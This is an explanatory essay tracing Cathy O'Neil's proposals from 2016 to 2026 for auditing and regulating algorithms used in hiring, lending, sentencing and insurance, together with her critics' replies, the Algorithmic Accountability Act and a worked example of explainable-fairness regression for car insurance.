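# Cathy O'Neil's proposals for regulating algorithms, 2016 to 2026

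## The 2016 programme: audits, disclosure and updated civil rights law

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and data scientist who campaigns for the regulation of algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an insurance policy or a longer prison sentence. She earned a doctorate in number theory at Harvard and taught at Barnard College in New York before joining the hedge fund D. E. Shaw as an analyst in 2007. After the 2008 crash she worked at RiskMetrics, a firm that modelled financial risk, and then as a data scientist in online advertising. In 2011 she joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality, and ran a weekly group on banking reform. Her book on harmful algorithms, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016, paperback 2017), ends with a chapter on how to regulate them. She also founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) in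 2016. Its mission, according to Amstat News (2023), is to develop standards for algorithmic accountability.

### Algorithms, proxies and the teacher score

O'Neil uses "algorithm" to mean a system that someone trains on past data and optimises for a chosen definition of success. Choosing the data and the goal takes judgement, so she calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics". She gives the example of family dinner, where she judges a meal partly by how healthy it was, while her sons might optimise for ice cream.

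O'Neil calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" if it is opaque, operates at large scale and damages the people it scores. Many such models rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something the modeller cannot observe. For example, a lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it may look at the applicant's postcode. A postcode can also stand in for race.

One of her examples is the score that New York City gave its schoolteachers. The method, value-added modelling, predicts each pupil's test result from earlier results and background, then attributes the difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. Tim Clifford, who had taught for 20 years, scored in the 6th percentile for 2008–09 and in the 96th a year later. Clifford (2012) wrote in *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief* that he had taught the same grade in the same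 school, with the same curriculum and many of the same lessons. He noted that the city's own margin of error was 35 percent in mathematics and 53 percent in English.

Clifford was not an isolated case. In *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2*, Rubinstein (2012) compared the mathematics and language arts scores that 5,675 elementary teachers received in the same year. The average gap was 22 points, and about one teacher in six had a gap of 40 or more. He had also found little correlation between teachers' scores in 2009 and 2010. O'Neil concludes that the scores "measure nothing". That goes a little far, since a noisy measure can carry some information when averaged over several years, but it is a fair warning against judging a teacher on a single year's score.

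In Washington, D.C., a similar score made up half of a teacher's evaluation, and in 2011 the school district dismissed 206 teachers with low ratings. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal. She suspected that staff at her pupils' previous school had corrected answers on their tests, which would have made a normal year with her look like a decline. A district official conceded that the erasures were "suggestive" but let the dismissal stand. After that, the district could not find out whether her score had been accurate. O'Neil calls this a feedback loop, in which the model's own results become the only evidence that it works.

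O'Neil uses "algorithmic audit" to mean a test of whether a system harms or discriminates against particular groups in a particular use. In American law, such a test matters most where courts recognise disparate impact, the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately hurts a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted this idea for employment in 1971, in a case about tests that screened out Black workers without a proven connection to the job, and upheld it for housing in 2015. Disparate impact suits decisions made by software because a claimant need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. O'Neil told John Light, in *When Algorithms Work Against Us* (2016), that hiring algorithms were "low-hanging fruit" because fair hiring laws already existed.

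### Mortgage ratings and a payday lender

O'Neil's distrust of unchecked numbers came from finance. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. AAA, the top grade, meant that a default was very unlikely, but the agencies gave it to bundles full of bad loans. In *Complicity*, a chapter of his book on the crisis, David Faber writes that the agencies protected their own profits instead of investors, as they were supposed to. O'Neil told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that the statisticians worked for companies selling ratings "that they didn't even believe in themselves".

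She then tried to fix the problem with better mathematics. The Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) summarises a talk in which she recalled that at RiskMetrics she had found a better way to measure the risk in credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's failure to pay. Nobody wanted it, she said, because it would have shown them more risk than they cared to admit. Her experience suggests that a sound measurement does little good if the party it embarrasses can ignore it. ORCAA's business plan was hard to reconcile with that lesson. In December 2016, when the firm had "zero clients", O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times that she would want to sign a non-disclosure agreement with any client and would not write up the results.

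The other formative case was a consumer fraud lawsuit against a payday lender, a company that makes small, short-term, expensive loans. She worked on it for the Illinois attorney general while writing the book. Illinois capped interest at about 36 percent a year. The lender kept its stated rate under the cap but also made borrowers buy an insurance product. In an invented example, a $300 loan at 36 percent costs $9 a month in interest. With a compulsory insurance fee of $120 a month, the borrower pays $129 a month, which is 43 percent of the loan, or 516 percent a year.

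O'Neil described the work in a July 2026 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*. She said the lender's staff, questioned under oath, claimed to have forgotten how the business ran, so she reconstructed it from the loan data. The effective rate was more than 500 percent, and borrowers had never been able to use the insurance as insurance. A single graph persuaded the judge, the company settled, and she helped work out the repayments. She did not name the lender, but her account closely fits a suit against All Credit Lenders, reported in the New York Times' *Costly Loans Are Drawing Attention From States* (2014). In that suit, the attorney general, Lisa Madigan, alleged that the firm used a job-loss protection fee to get around the 36 percent cap.

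It bothered O'Neil afterwards that the measurement was lost when the case ended. Another state would have to hire her and start again. She concluded that every lender should have to publish such a figure each quarter, much as companies file financial statements, and that employers could do the same for bias in their hiring software. This is her recollection ten years later. In the book's concluding chapter, she asks for audits and open models but does not mention a quarterly filing.

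### From an oath to audits

That chapter opens with a reason not to leave the matter to the market. In 1996 IBM extended medical benefits to its employees' same-sex partners because it was competing for staff with firms that already did so. A payday lender has no such incentive, because its model makes money and the people it harms are mostly poor and have little political influence. O'Neil's precedent is the safety law of the early twentieth century, when 3,242 miners died in American coal mines in 1907 alone. Binding standards raised costs for every company, which protected those that did not want to exploit their workers from competitors that did.

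O'Neil first proposes that modellers take an oath, as doctors do. She borrows one written after the 2008 crash by two financial engineers, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott. Those who take it promise to remember that the world does not satisfy their equations, and to tell the people who use a model about its assumptions and oversights. O'Neil considers the oath insufficient because self-regulation will "rein in only the scrupulous", and even a scrupulous analyst has a boss who wants a particular answer. She had seen this in 2013 as an unpaid intern on a New York City project about homelessness. A colleague found that families with federal Section 8 housing vouchers tended to leave the shelters for good, but the city had been moving families off those vouchers. At a meeting with officials, somebody demanded that the team remove the slide showing this finding, and it went no further.

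Regulators would therefore need their own measure of success. O'Neil gives the example of someone who searches for food stamps and clicks on an advertisement for a go-between. The search engine earns up to a dollar or two, the go-between sells the person's details to for-profit colleges, and every company involved records a success. A regulator would count the harm to the searcher. O'Neil admits that fairness is hard to quantify and proposes starting with rough checks, such as flagging any service for which people in some postcodes pay twice the average.

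O'Neil proposed that auditors begin by treating a model as a black box, feeding it data or collecting its outputs and inferring its assumptions from the results. Researchers at Princeton were already doing this with software robots that posed online as rich and poor, male and female users, to see how websites treated each. ProPublica had asked readers to send in the campaign emails they received in 2012 and used them to reconstruct how the Obama campaign chose its messages. It found nothing sinister, which O'Neil also counts as a useful result. Google limited such audits by prohibiting researchers from creating fake profiles in bulk, and Facebook's real-name requirement had much the same effect. She wanted both companies to give outsiders access, arguing that internal auditors tend to find what they expect and have reasons to keep quiet about the rest.

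O'Neil told Light that only certain classes of algorithm, including hiring systems, should have to meet a format that makes them easy to check, and that her "fantasy" was a new regulatory body to check them. She considered ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in Florida on their risk of reoffending, the best existing model. The journalists published their data and methods so that anyone who disliked the analysis could redo it. But she told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation fell short of a full audit because it had not weighed what the police and civil rights groups each stood to lose from a wrong score.

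O'Neil thinks some models would fail so badly that the only remedy is to drop them. Her example is the teacher score, and she wants schools to stop building such tools for "the next decade or two". Eric Siegel, a machine learning consultant, disagreed in *Disarming ‘Weapons of Math Destruction’* (2017), a friendly review for INFORMS, a society of operations researchers. He argued that the flaw could be repaired and that the book as a whole amounts to advice to "turn it all off". This is unfair to the concluding chapter, which is mostly about how to keep models running under supervision. He is partly right about teachers. More years of data would make the scores steadier, but each class would still have only 25 or 30 pupils, and a school that must decide this summer cannot wait for more data.

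### What the law covered and what she would add

O'Neil wanted government to start by enforcing and extending existing laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers see the data behind their credit scores and correct mistakes, but she writes that companies often ignored the complaints. She would also give people the right to be alerted whenever someone uses a credit score to judge them, to see all the information behind the score, and to challenge it. The Act already required lenders and employers who rejected someone over a credit report to say so. Her alert would also cover uses that don't end in a formal refusal.

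The Act did not help people who were given other kinds of scores. A Brooklyn mathematics teacher, writing for the Harvard Graduate School of Education, found that one of his published ratings was based on 48 pupils he had never taught. The city knew of the error but refused to correct it, and released the rating to the press.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to take race or sex into account, but O'Neil saw that nothing in it expressly stopped a scoring company from using postcodes instead. Someone might challenge such a rule with a disparate impact claim, but they would have to show its effects. Discrimination was much easier to expose in mortgages than in car loans, because mortgage lenders had to record applicants' race and car lenders did not. She therefore wants auditors to have data on race, even where the model must not use it.

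She argues that both credit laws should also cover "e-scores", the substitute scores that newer lenders compute from whatever data they can find, including online behaviour. ZestFinance, a payday lender described in the book, checked whether applicants used capital letters correctly.

The Americans with Disabilities Act barred employers from requiring a medical examination before offering a job. A personality test is not formally a medical examination, but it can filter out people with mental illness, as can a health or reputation score bought from a data company. O'Neil proposed extending the Act to cover these tests and scores, as well as predictions of future illness. Her example of such a prediction, an applicant whose genome shows a high risk of breast cancer, was a poor one because the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 already prohibited employers from acting on genetic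 data. The gap in the law was predictions based on shopping, searches or fitness trackers.

Much of that material also fell outside the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rules bind doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the firms that handle records for them. They generally did not cover apps that logged the same symptoms or brokers that inferred them from web searches. O'Neil would protect health data regardless of who holds it.

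O'Neil writes that the United States could move towards European rules "if we want to bring out the big guns". Under those rules, she says, companies need a user's consent to collect data and may not reuse it for another purpose. This simplifies European law, which allowed several grounds for processing data besides consent. She doubts the value of consent, because people click through legal boxes they cannot understand. She values the limit on reuse because it would cut off the brokers whose files are used to produce e-scores.

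Finally, O'Neil argues that models with a significant effect on people's lives should be open to the public. She imagines a phone app that would show a customer short of money whether skipping the phone bill or the electricity bill would do more damage to her credit score. Officials usually object that people would game an open model. O'Neil answered in the Los Angeles Times that only a weak model can be gamed. Her argument holds for a credit score, which people improve by paying their bills, but less well for a prison questionnaire that relies on inmates' own answers about their friends.

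### Fairness at the price of accuracy

Most of these reforms would remove information from a model, which usually makes its predictions less accurate. O'Neil accepts this, and when asked whether society should sacrifice accuracy for fairness, she answers, "In some cases, yes." She would let Amazon and Netflix sort their customers as they please, but would not give courts the same freedom. Her main example is the LSI-R, a questionnaire that some states used to guide sentencing. It asks about prior convictions, which she thinks relevant, and also about first contact with the police and the criminal records of friends and relatives. She would remove the questions about background, arguing that a court would never admit such evidence.

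Collins (2017), in an early review titled *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, points out a mistake in this argument. Courts exclude such facts when deciding guilt, but at sentencing they routinely hear about a defendant's upbringing and associates. He asks whether O'Neil's complaint is about the algorithm or about criminal justice in general. He is right about sentencing, and this removes her simplest argument for deleting the questions. Her complaint about secrecy still stands, because a weight hidden in a score leaves no record of the kind that court testimony does. In 1997 a psychologist told a Texas jury that being Black made a defendant more dangerous. A stenographer wrote it down, and the state's attorney general later found the same testimony in six other cases and called for new hearings.

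A recidivism model learns from arrests and convictions rather than from crimes themselves. O'Neil cites a New York Civil Liberties Union study in which young Black and Latino men made up 4.7 percent of the city's population but 40.6 percent of police stops. More than 90 percent of those stopped were innocent. A model may predict future contact with that police force quite accurately. Dropping the question about early police contact would reduce that accuracy, but a court has little reason to want accuracy of this kind.

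Collins's argument is stronger on credit. ZestFinance's odd proxies let it charge about 60 percent less than the usual payday loan. O'Neil focuses on the borrower who pays more because of bad spelling, while Collins points to the borrowers who got cheap loans because the lender could distinguish them more precisely from worse risks. If a rule forbids the proxy, the lender falls back on a cruder one, possibly the postcode. Other poor people then lose out, and O'Neil doesn't explain in her chapter how to weigh them against those the rule protects.

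He also objects that she compares algorithms with perfection instead of with the loan officers and judges they replace. She claims that human decisions can evolve while a model stays the same until an engineer changes it, and he reasonably asks for evidence that people adapt, given how little workplace bias training seems to achieve. But the book includes the comparison he wants. For sentencing, she proposes comparing judges' decisions before and after the scores were introduced. She has no doubt that some judges were already harder on poor and minority defendants, and she allows that the software might temper their judgements in some cases and not in others. By December 2016 she had said more bluntly in the Los Angeles Times that an audit could find an algorithm racist but still better than the status quo. She said the people with a stake in the outcome, not the data scientist, should then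 decide whether to keep it.

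## 2017 to 2020: The case for binding rules and the first objections

In her TED talk *The era of blind faith in big data must end* (2017), O'Neil divided an algorithmic audit into four checks. In one example, she imagined a reform at Fox News, which had ousted its founder, Roger Ailes, after more than 20 women complained of sexual harassment. If the network trained hiring software on 21 years of job applications and counted as successful anyone who stayed four years and won at least one promotion, the software would filter out women because they did not look like the people who had succeeded there before.

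An auditor would start with the data. Arrest records, for instance, exaggerate drug use among Black Americans because police are four or five times more likely to arrest them than white Americans, though both groups smoke marijuana at the same rate. The auditor would then question how the system defines success, since a promotion at Fox News might show only that the company's culture favoured someone. Third, the auditor would check how often the system makes errors, whom they affect and how much harm they do. Finally, the auditor would look for long-term feedback loops. As in her book, O'Neil did not expect the market to correct unfair algorithms, because "there's a lot of money to be made in unfairness". She still wanted a government regulator, but Business Insider's *Algorithms are a 'weapon of math destruction' that need to be regulated* reported that she was not counting on the Trump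 administration to create one.

### The cost of fairness

O'Neil turned the remark about money into an economic argument in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. A company that wants a fair algorithm has to pay for monitoring. It also gives up profit, because adding any other condition to a model built to maximize profit can only lower what it earns. Competitors that leave their models alone keep that money, so no company will go first unless it has to. A law that binds them all removes this disadvantage, as mine safety law did in her book's example, and companies compete on customer service or ease of use instead.

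Her evidence that fairness costs money came from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They then imagined a lender that breaks even on a group of borrowers when 82 percent of them repay. For such a lender, one default wipes out the gains from about four and a half good loans. They calculated its profit under five rules:

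| Rule | How the lender sets its cut-off scores | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate cut-off for each racial group, at the point where lending stops paying | 100% |
| Race blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | As for equal opportunity, and the same share of defaulters in each group also gets a loan | 80.2% |
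| Demographic parity | The same share of each group gets a loan | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender money because the scores predict repayment less accurately for minorities, and the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose repayment it predicts least accurately. More accurate scores would reduce the loss. Hardt, Price and Srebro saw this as an advantage because the lender, unlike the borrower, can pay for better predictions.

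The figures support O'Neil's premise, but the cost ranges from under 1 percent to about 30 percent depending on how "fair" is defined. The cheapest rule, race blindness, is roughly what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already required. Equal opportunity, as calculated here, needs a different cut-off for each race, which the same Act seems to forbid. A legislature that followed her argument would have to choose a definition and perhaps amend the existing law. The calculation also left out competitors, so it doesn't show how much business a fair lender would lose to them. Other evidence was scarce, and *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) found only three earlier studies of algorithmic discrimination in the field.

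### Who decides what is fair

O'Neil wanted the public to debate values first and data scientists to translate the outcome into code, rather than choose the definition themselves. She had told the Los Angeles Times in 2016 that algorithms should be "formal versions of conversations that have already taken place".

In the Cato essay, O'Neil gave the example of a California group building software to decide which reports of child abuse deserved a visit from a caseworker. A false alarm could end with a family losing a child, while a missed case could leave a child with an abuser. Training the software requires deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, and O'Neil thought a programmer had no special authority to decide that. She thought the programmer's job was to make the trade-off visible and then monitor the errors, including how they affected different groups.

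She contrasted this with Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. It treated income as steady all year, so it wrongly flagged many people whose earnings varied. By her account, the number of letters rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month. She argued that the department had optimised the system for savings and gave little attention to false positives.

The division of labour is hard to maintain because citizens might agree that lenders should treat races equally without having any view on equalized odds. Whoever turns that agreement into a formula then makes a choice worth a fifth of the lender's profit. O'Neil's safeguard is openness about such choices. She did not say who would convene the debate, beyond "a group of people who take the job seriously".

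### Replies from Watney and Sanchez

Cato Unbound published three replies. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected O'Neil's claim that every algorithm has an ethical dilemma at its heart. He wrote that a program that plays checkers has none, and that a tool becomes morally significant only when people use it for something that matters. He therefore wanted oversight to depend on the use, with stricter rules for software that recommends prison sentences than for a dating app.

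For private companies, Watney saw no need for a "sweeping new regulatory apparatus", because discrimination law already applied to sensitive decisions and companies had reputations to protect. He also noted that all the concrete harms in O'Neil's essay came from government: the teacher scores, the recidivism scores, the Australian debt letters and an admissions program that had discriminated against women and foreigners at St George's, a public teaching hospital in London. Watney blamed public purchasing, which lacks the feedback of a competitive market.

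Watney was willing to hold the state to strict rules. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because proprietary software rated him high risk, and the state supreme court refused to let him examine the software. Watney wanted all software of this kind to be open source, even if that gave developers less reason to improve it. But he also credited risk scores with making bail reform possible in New Jersey, where the jail population fell by 20 percent in six months. He worried that O'Neil's readers would decide bias was inevitable and campaign against such tools altogether.

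Watney counted the examples correctly, but O'Neil's book had plenty of private ones, including lenders and employers. She had also said in her TED talk that private companies built the teacher and police software and sold it to governments. The two hardly disagreed about varying the oversight, since her own proposals singled out high-stakes uses such as hiring. They differed mainly over whether existing law was enough. O'Neil complained that nobody applied it to software. She later told SuperDataScience that the agencies enforcing discrimination law did not measure bias in hiring algorithms because they did not know how.

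Julian Sanchez, a Cato fellow who works on privacy and surveillance, agreed with much of O'Neil's diagnosis, but in *What to Expect When Everyone’s Collecting* (2017) he opposed having a regulator review private algorithms before companies use them. He argued that many faults appear only once a system is running, and that if each correction needs a new review, a company may find it cheaper to deny a fault than to fix it. He expected the market to deal with plain mistakes, because a bank that keeps turning away good borrowers loses money. This does not answer O'Neil's main argument, which was about profitable unfairness.

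Sanchez thought feedback loops were the hardest cases. When many institutions use similar models, they may all rate the same person as high risk, and the resulting hardship may make the prediction come true. No single company causes this, so a regulator that examines one algorithm at a time is unlikely to foresee it.

He also discussed O'Neil's complaint that car insurers charge poor people more for living in areas with more theft. He wrote that she had shown the prices seemed unfair, but not that they were wrong. If society owed these drivers help, he saw no obvious reason to provide it by making insurers carry the risk and hiding its true price.

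Sanchez's alternative to advance review was to encourage companies to let outside researchers look for harms that did not hurt short-term profits. Problems that recurred in one industry could then lead to rules for that industry. He added that automation can make bias easier to tackle, because critics can focus on one biased hiring program instead of prejudice spread over millions of separate hiring decisions.

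The third respondent, the journalist Laura Hudson, sided with O'Neil and wanted algorithms to be proven fairer than people before institutions relied on them. The editors had planned a month of discussion, but the issue ends with Sanchez's essay and contains no reply from O'Neil to her critics.

In some of her later positions, O'Neil partly agrees with these critics. Her firm, ORCAA, tests a particular tool on data from a specific use, which fits Watney's advice. *Auditing as Policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a memo published by the OECD, discusses mandatory audits to reduce harm from systems already in use, where the faults that worried Sanchez would show up. On insurance, she came to accept that a legitimate factor can justify a gap between groups. Feedback loops between companies remain the hardest case for her, because an audit of one tool does not cover the others.

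### A call for an academic institute

Sanchez's remedy depends on researchers with the time and independence to examine companies' models, and O'Neil doubted that universities were supplying them. In *The Ivory Tower Can’t Keep Ignoring Tech* (2017), a New York Times article, she wrote that academics had been "asleep at the wheel". She said companies kept the data to themselves and hired away the people best able to study it, while no department wanted to give up a permanent post for the subject. She proposed an institute that would teach ethics to future engineers through real cases and bring specialists together to find gaps in regulation. It would also convene a committee on standards for human experimentation that technology companies could adopt.

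Academics objected that the field she called for already existed. Chopra (2017), in *Contra Cathy O’Neil, The ‘Ivory Tower’ Does Not ‘Ignore Tech’*, pointed to science and technology studies and to legal scholars such as Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron. In *The Study of Technology* (2017), a letter in The New York Times, scholars at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote that such research went back decades. Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017) cited mathematical work on privacy and fairness in *CCC Responds to New York Times Article*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research. Their co-author Cynthia Dwork had published on fairness with Hardt in 2012, and O'Neil had relied on Hardt's later paper three months before her article. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, shared Watney's worry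 about her tone. He argued that it could lead to defeatism, according to a summary in Boise State University's *Awake on the Autobahn* (2018).

O'Neil accepted some of the criticism in the comments on her blog post *Op Ed in the NY Times* (2017). She regretted not mentioning the people in the field and said her main target was university administrations that sidelined their research. That is a better complaint than the one she published, because her critics could easily list scholars and journals without showing that the scholars had secure funding or access to company data.

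### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In April 2019 Democrats in Congress introduced a bill that came close to what O'Neil wanted. Ron Wyden (2019), who presented it in the Senate, said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would write rules requiring companies to conduct impact assessments of sensitive algorithms, both new and existing. The assessments would examine accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. Companies would also have to evaluate how their information systems protected personal data, and correct any problems they found.

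O'Neil supported the bill in her Bloomberg Opinion column *Yes, Government Should Regulate Automated Decision-Making*. She wrote that third-party auditors would carry out the inquiries, and that companies would have to provide evidence that new algorithms were fair and accurate before being allowed to use them. The bill was weaker than she described. Companies had to assess new high-risk systems before using them, but they could do this themselves and had to consult outside auditors only where reasonably possible. They then had to make reasonable efforts to address what they found, but they did not need the FTC's approval before using a system. O'Neil disclosed in the column that she ran an auditing company, which would have gained from the stronger rule she described.

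She also wrote that the bill applied only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue. New (2019) notes in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* that it would also have covered smaller companies with data on a million consumers or devices. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, he opposed the bill as drafted. He argued that a risky decision is risky whether a person or a program makes it, and that a law aimed only at programs would discourage companies from using them. He also objected that the bill did not explain how companies would assess software that developers constantly update. He thought its definitions were so broad that they could cover a clothing shop that recorded customers' gender to plan its floor space. However, he wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, whereas the bill let them keep the assessments private.

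New's point about updates is the most practical of these, and it repeats Sanchez's concern about friction. New's point about human decisions is weaker. Discrimination law already binds managers and loan officers, and an auditor can run a program on thousands of test cases but cannot do the same with a loan officer.

Neither chamber voted on the bill. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists the Senate version as dead after its referral to the commerce committee, and the House version also died in committee. Senators introduced another version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), which went to the same Senate committee. This version extended the assessments to "augmented critical decision processes", meaning decisions that involve software. That partly answered New's objection, but the bill still didn't cover decisions that people make without software.

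### Why O'Neil expected little from voluntary audits

New would have preferred voluntary assessments with some legal protection. If a company had assessed its system to the FTC's standard and the system still did harm, the agency would presume no bad intent and could allow 30 or 60 days for repairs. This would partly address an obstacle O'Neil knew from her own business. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), she said she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and the company would lose "plausible deniability". A grace period helps only if the company can fix the problem, so it would not have helped with the problems these lawyers feared.

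Optum, part of the health insurance group UnitedHealth, was one of the companies that declined to pay for O'Neil's help. She told SuperDataScience in 2026 that she had approached Optum soon after founding ORCAA and warned its executives that their algorithms might be racist, given the history of poor health care for Black Americans.

In 2019 a study in the journal *Science* examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program scored patients by their predicted future costs, as a proxy for medical need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of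 patients selected from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The study did not name the program, but ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the program, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019).

O'Neil was recalling the meeting years later, and nobody can know whether ORCAA would have found this fault, but her check on the definition of success is meant to catch faults of this kind. The case also exposes a gap in Sanchez's argument about the market. The program predicted costs well, so a buyer who judged it by its predictions had no reason to complain. But outside researchers uncovered the problem, much as Sanchez had hoped they would.

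### The four-step plan of 2020

By February 2020 O'Neil had no "enormous hopes for self regulation". She told AlgorithmWatch in an email interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, while the companies with destructive ones would never hire her. She had tried to sell audits to large employers that used hiring software, arguing that they would be responsible if it went wrong, but they did not believe her. ORCAA had produced only one audit report meant for the public, for the company Rentlogic, and the contract did not oblige Rentlogic to release it.

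She proposed a plan with four steps:

1. For each law, lawmakers define what compliance means for an algorithm, for example what hiring software must do to satisfy the Americans with Disabilities Act.
2. Auditors develop tools that test algorithms against those definitions.
3. They publish their methods and regularly post the results, so that people can challenge them.
4. Companies may use only algorithms that have passed an audit for all the relevant laws.

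O'Neil's plan is a fairly good answer to Watney, because it begins by working out what existing laws require of software. In an earlier Bloomberg column, which e-flux's *How to Manage Our Algorithmic Overlords* reprints in part, she had asked at minimum for basic facts about any powerful algorithm's data, uses and error rates, with the errors broken down by race and gender. The plan's third step goes further than that. Sanchez's objection applies again to the fourth step. O'Neil did not say whether a company that changed an approved algorithm would have to stop using it until an auditor had tested it again.

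O'Neil's first step, which may be the hardest, was to write an explicit rule for what makes a hiring algorithm, for example, not racist. She called this "not a trivial matter" but "doable". Hardt, Price and Srebro had shown in 2016 why such a rule cannot rest on statistics alone. They described two kinds of credit score. The first combines an applicant's financial record with something like the language spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals race. The second uses income, which affects repayment directly but also differs between races. They constructed the two cases so that the scores, the applicants' races and the repayment records matched exactly. A test limited to those three things cannot tell the scores apart, even though only the first uses a stand-in for race. A workable rule therefore also has to specify which variables a lender may use.

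## 2021 to 2025: Turning legal duties into measurements

O'Neil's procedure for deciding which variables a company may use is called explainable fairness. It is one part of a longer audit that she presented to a committee of the California State Assembly in May 2025. Her slides, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), divide the audit into identifying harms, defining metrics and setting targets.

To identify harms, the auditor draws up an ethical matrix, a grid with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each concern. The auditor asks people inside and outside the company what legal or ethical problems the system could cause them, then colours the cells to show the most serious risks. For example, an applicant who stammers may worry that software will mark down her recorded interview. The auditor could test for this by comparing pass rates for people with and without a speech impairment, and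 agree with the employer what to do if the rates differ. O'Neil had wanted a debate about values since 2016, and the matrix provides a setting for it, although the auditor still chooses whom to consult.

The main risks then become dials in a "cockpit", a set of continuous measurements with warning limits for one system in one use. The designers decide who takes each measurement, which readings trigger a warning and which require someone to intervene. This partly addresses New and Sanchez's concern about software that changes after its review. A dial can show a new problem without a full repeat of the audit, but only if the designers chose to measure it.

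### Explainable fairness

In *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel proposed a procedure for regulators. The auditor chooses the protected groups and an outcome, then measures the gap between the groups. If the gap is large, the company may propose a legitimate factor to explain it. If the regulator accepts the factor, the auditor accounts for it and measures again. The algorithm counts as fair once the remaining gap is small, and as unfair if the company runs out of valid explanations first.

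ORCAA gives the example of an employer that interviews fewer women than men. If the men who applied had more years of relevant experience, the auditor would compare men and women with similar experience. A large remaining gap would mean the employer had a problem.

The verdict applies only to the chosen outcome. In ORCAA's earlier slides, *Explainable Fairness* (2022), an auditor of student loans picks one outcome from a list: the loan offer, the interest rate, the length of the loan or the consequences of late payment. An auditor who looked only at approvals would miss discrimination by a lender that approved Black and white students equally often but charged Black students more. The procedure also doesn't specify how large a gap must be to count. In the slides, the regulator and the industry negotiate which factors are legitimate, without the people being scored.

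### A worked example: car insurance

The 2022 slides apply the procedure to car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio (LR), which is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects. A premium covers losses, expenses and profit, so:

LR = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

A low loss ratio means the insurer keeps more of each dollar a customer pays. This measure addresses Sanchez's objection that higher prices in areas with more theft may be accurate. If theft raises claims and premiums in the same proportion, the loss ratio stays the same and the insurer passes.

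In an invented example, drivers in one group each pay $1,000 a year and cost the insurer an average of $700 in claims, a loss ratio of 0.70. Drivers in a second group each pay $1,250 and cost an average of $750, a loss ratio of 0.60. The second group costs more to insure, but at the first group's loss ratio its members would each pay about $1,071, so the insurer has to explain the remaining $179 of each premium.

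ORCAA would infer each driver's race from name and address, then set Race to 1 for white, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers and to 0 for everyone else. The auditor first fits this equation:

LR = c + β1·Race + ε

Here c is the average loss ratio when Race is 0, β1 is the gap between the groups and ε is the variation the equation does not explain. In the example, c is 0.60 and β1 is 0.10. The audit would end here if β1 were very small or not statistically significant. Most drivers make no claim in a given year, so loss ratios vary widely, and an insurer with few policies could pass the significance test despite a large gap. The coding also combines Black, Latino and Native American drivers, which could hide the overcharging of one group.

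If the gap is significant, the insurer can propose legitimate factors. Suppose the regulator accepts the value of the car and the driver's FICO score, a widely used credit score:

LR = c + β1·Race + β2·Value + β3·FICO + ε

Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the first group's cars are worth $10,000 more on average and its credit scores are 70 points higher. With value in tens of thousands of dollars and FICO in hundreds of points, the fitted equation might be:

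LR = −0.08 + 0.01·Race + 0.02·Value + 0.10·FICO

Car value then accounts for 0.02 of the original gap and credit scores for 0.07, leaving 0.01 unexplained. If car value and credit score are unrelated within each group, the results are:

| Factors the regulator accepts | Unexplained gap (β1) | Result if the limit is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Fail |
| Car value | 0.08 | Fail |
| Car value and credit score | 0.01 | Pass |

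The drivers and their premiums are the same in every row, but the insurer passes only if the regulator accepts credit scores. Those scores may reflect past discrimination, for example by lenders who denied a family cheap credit.

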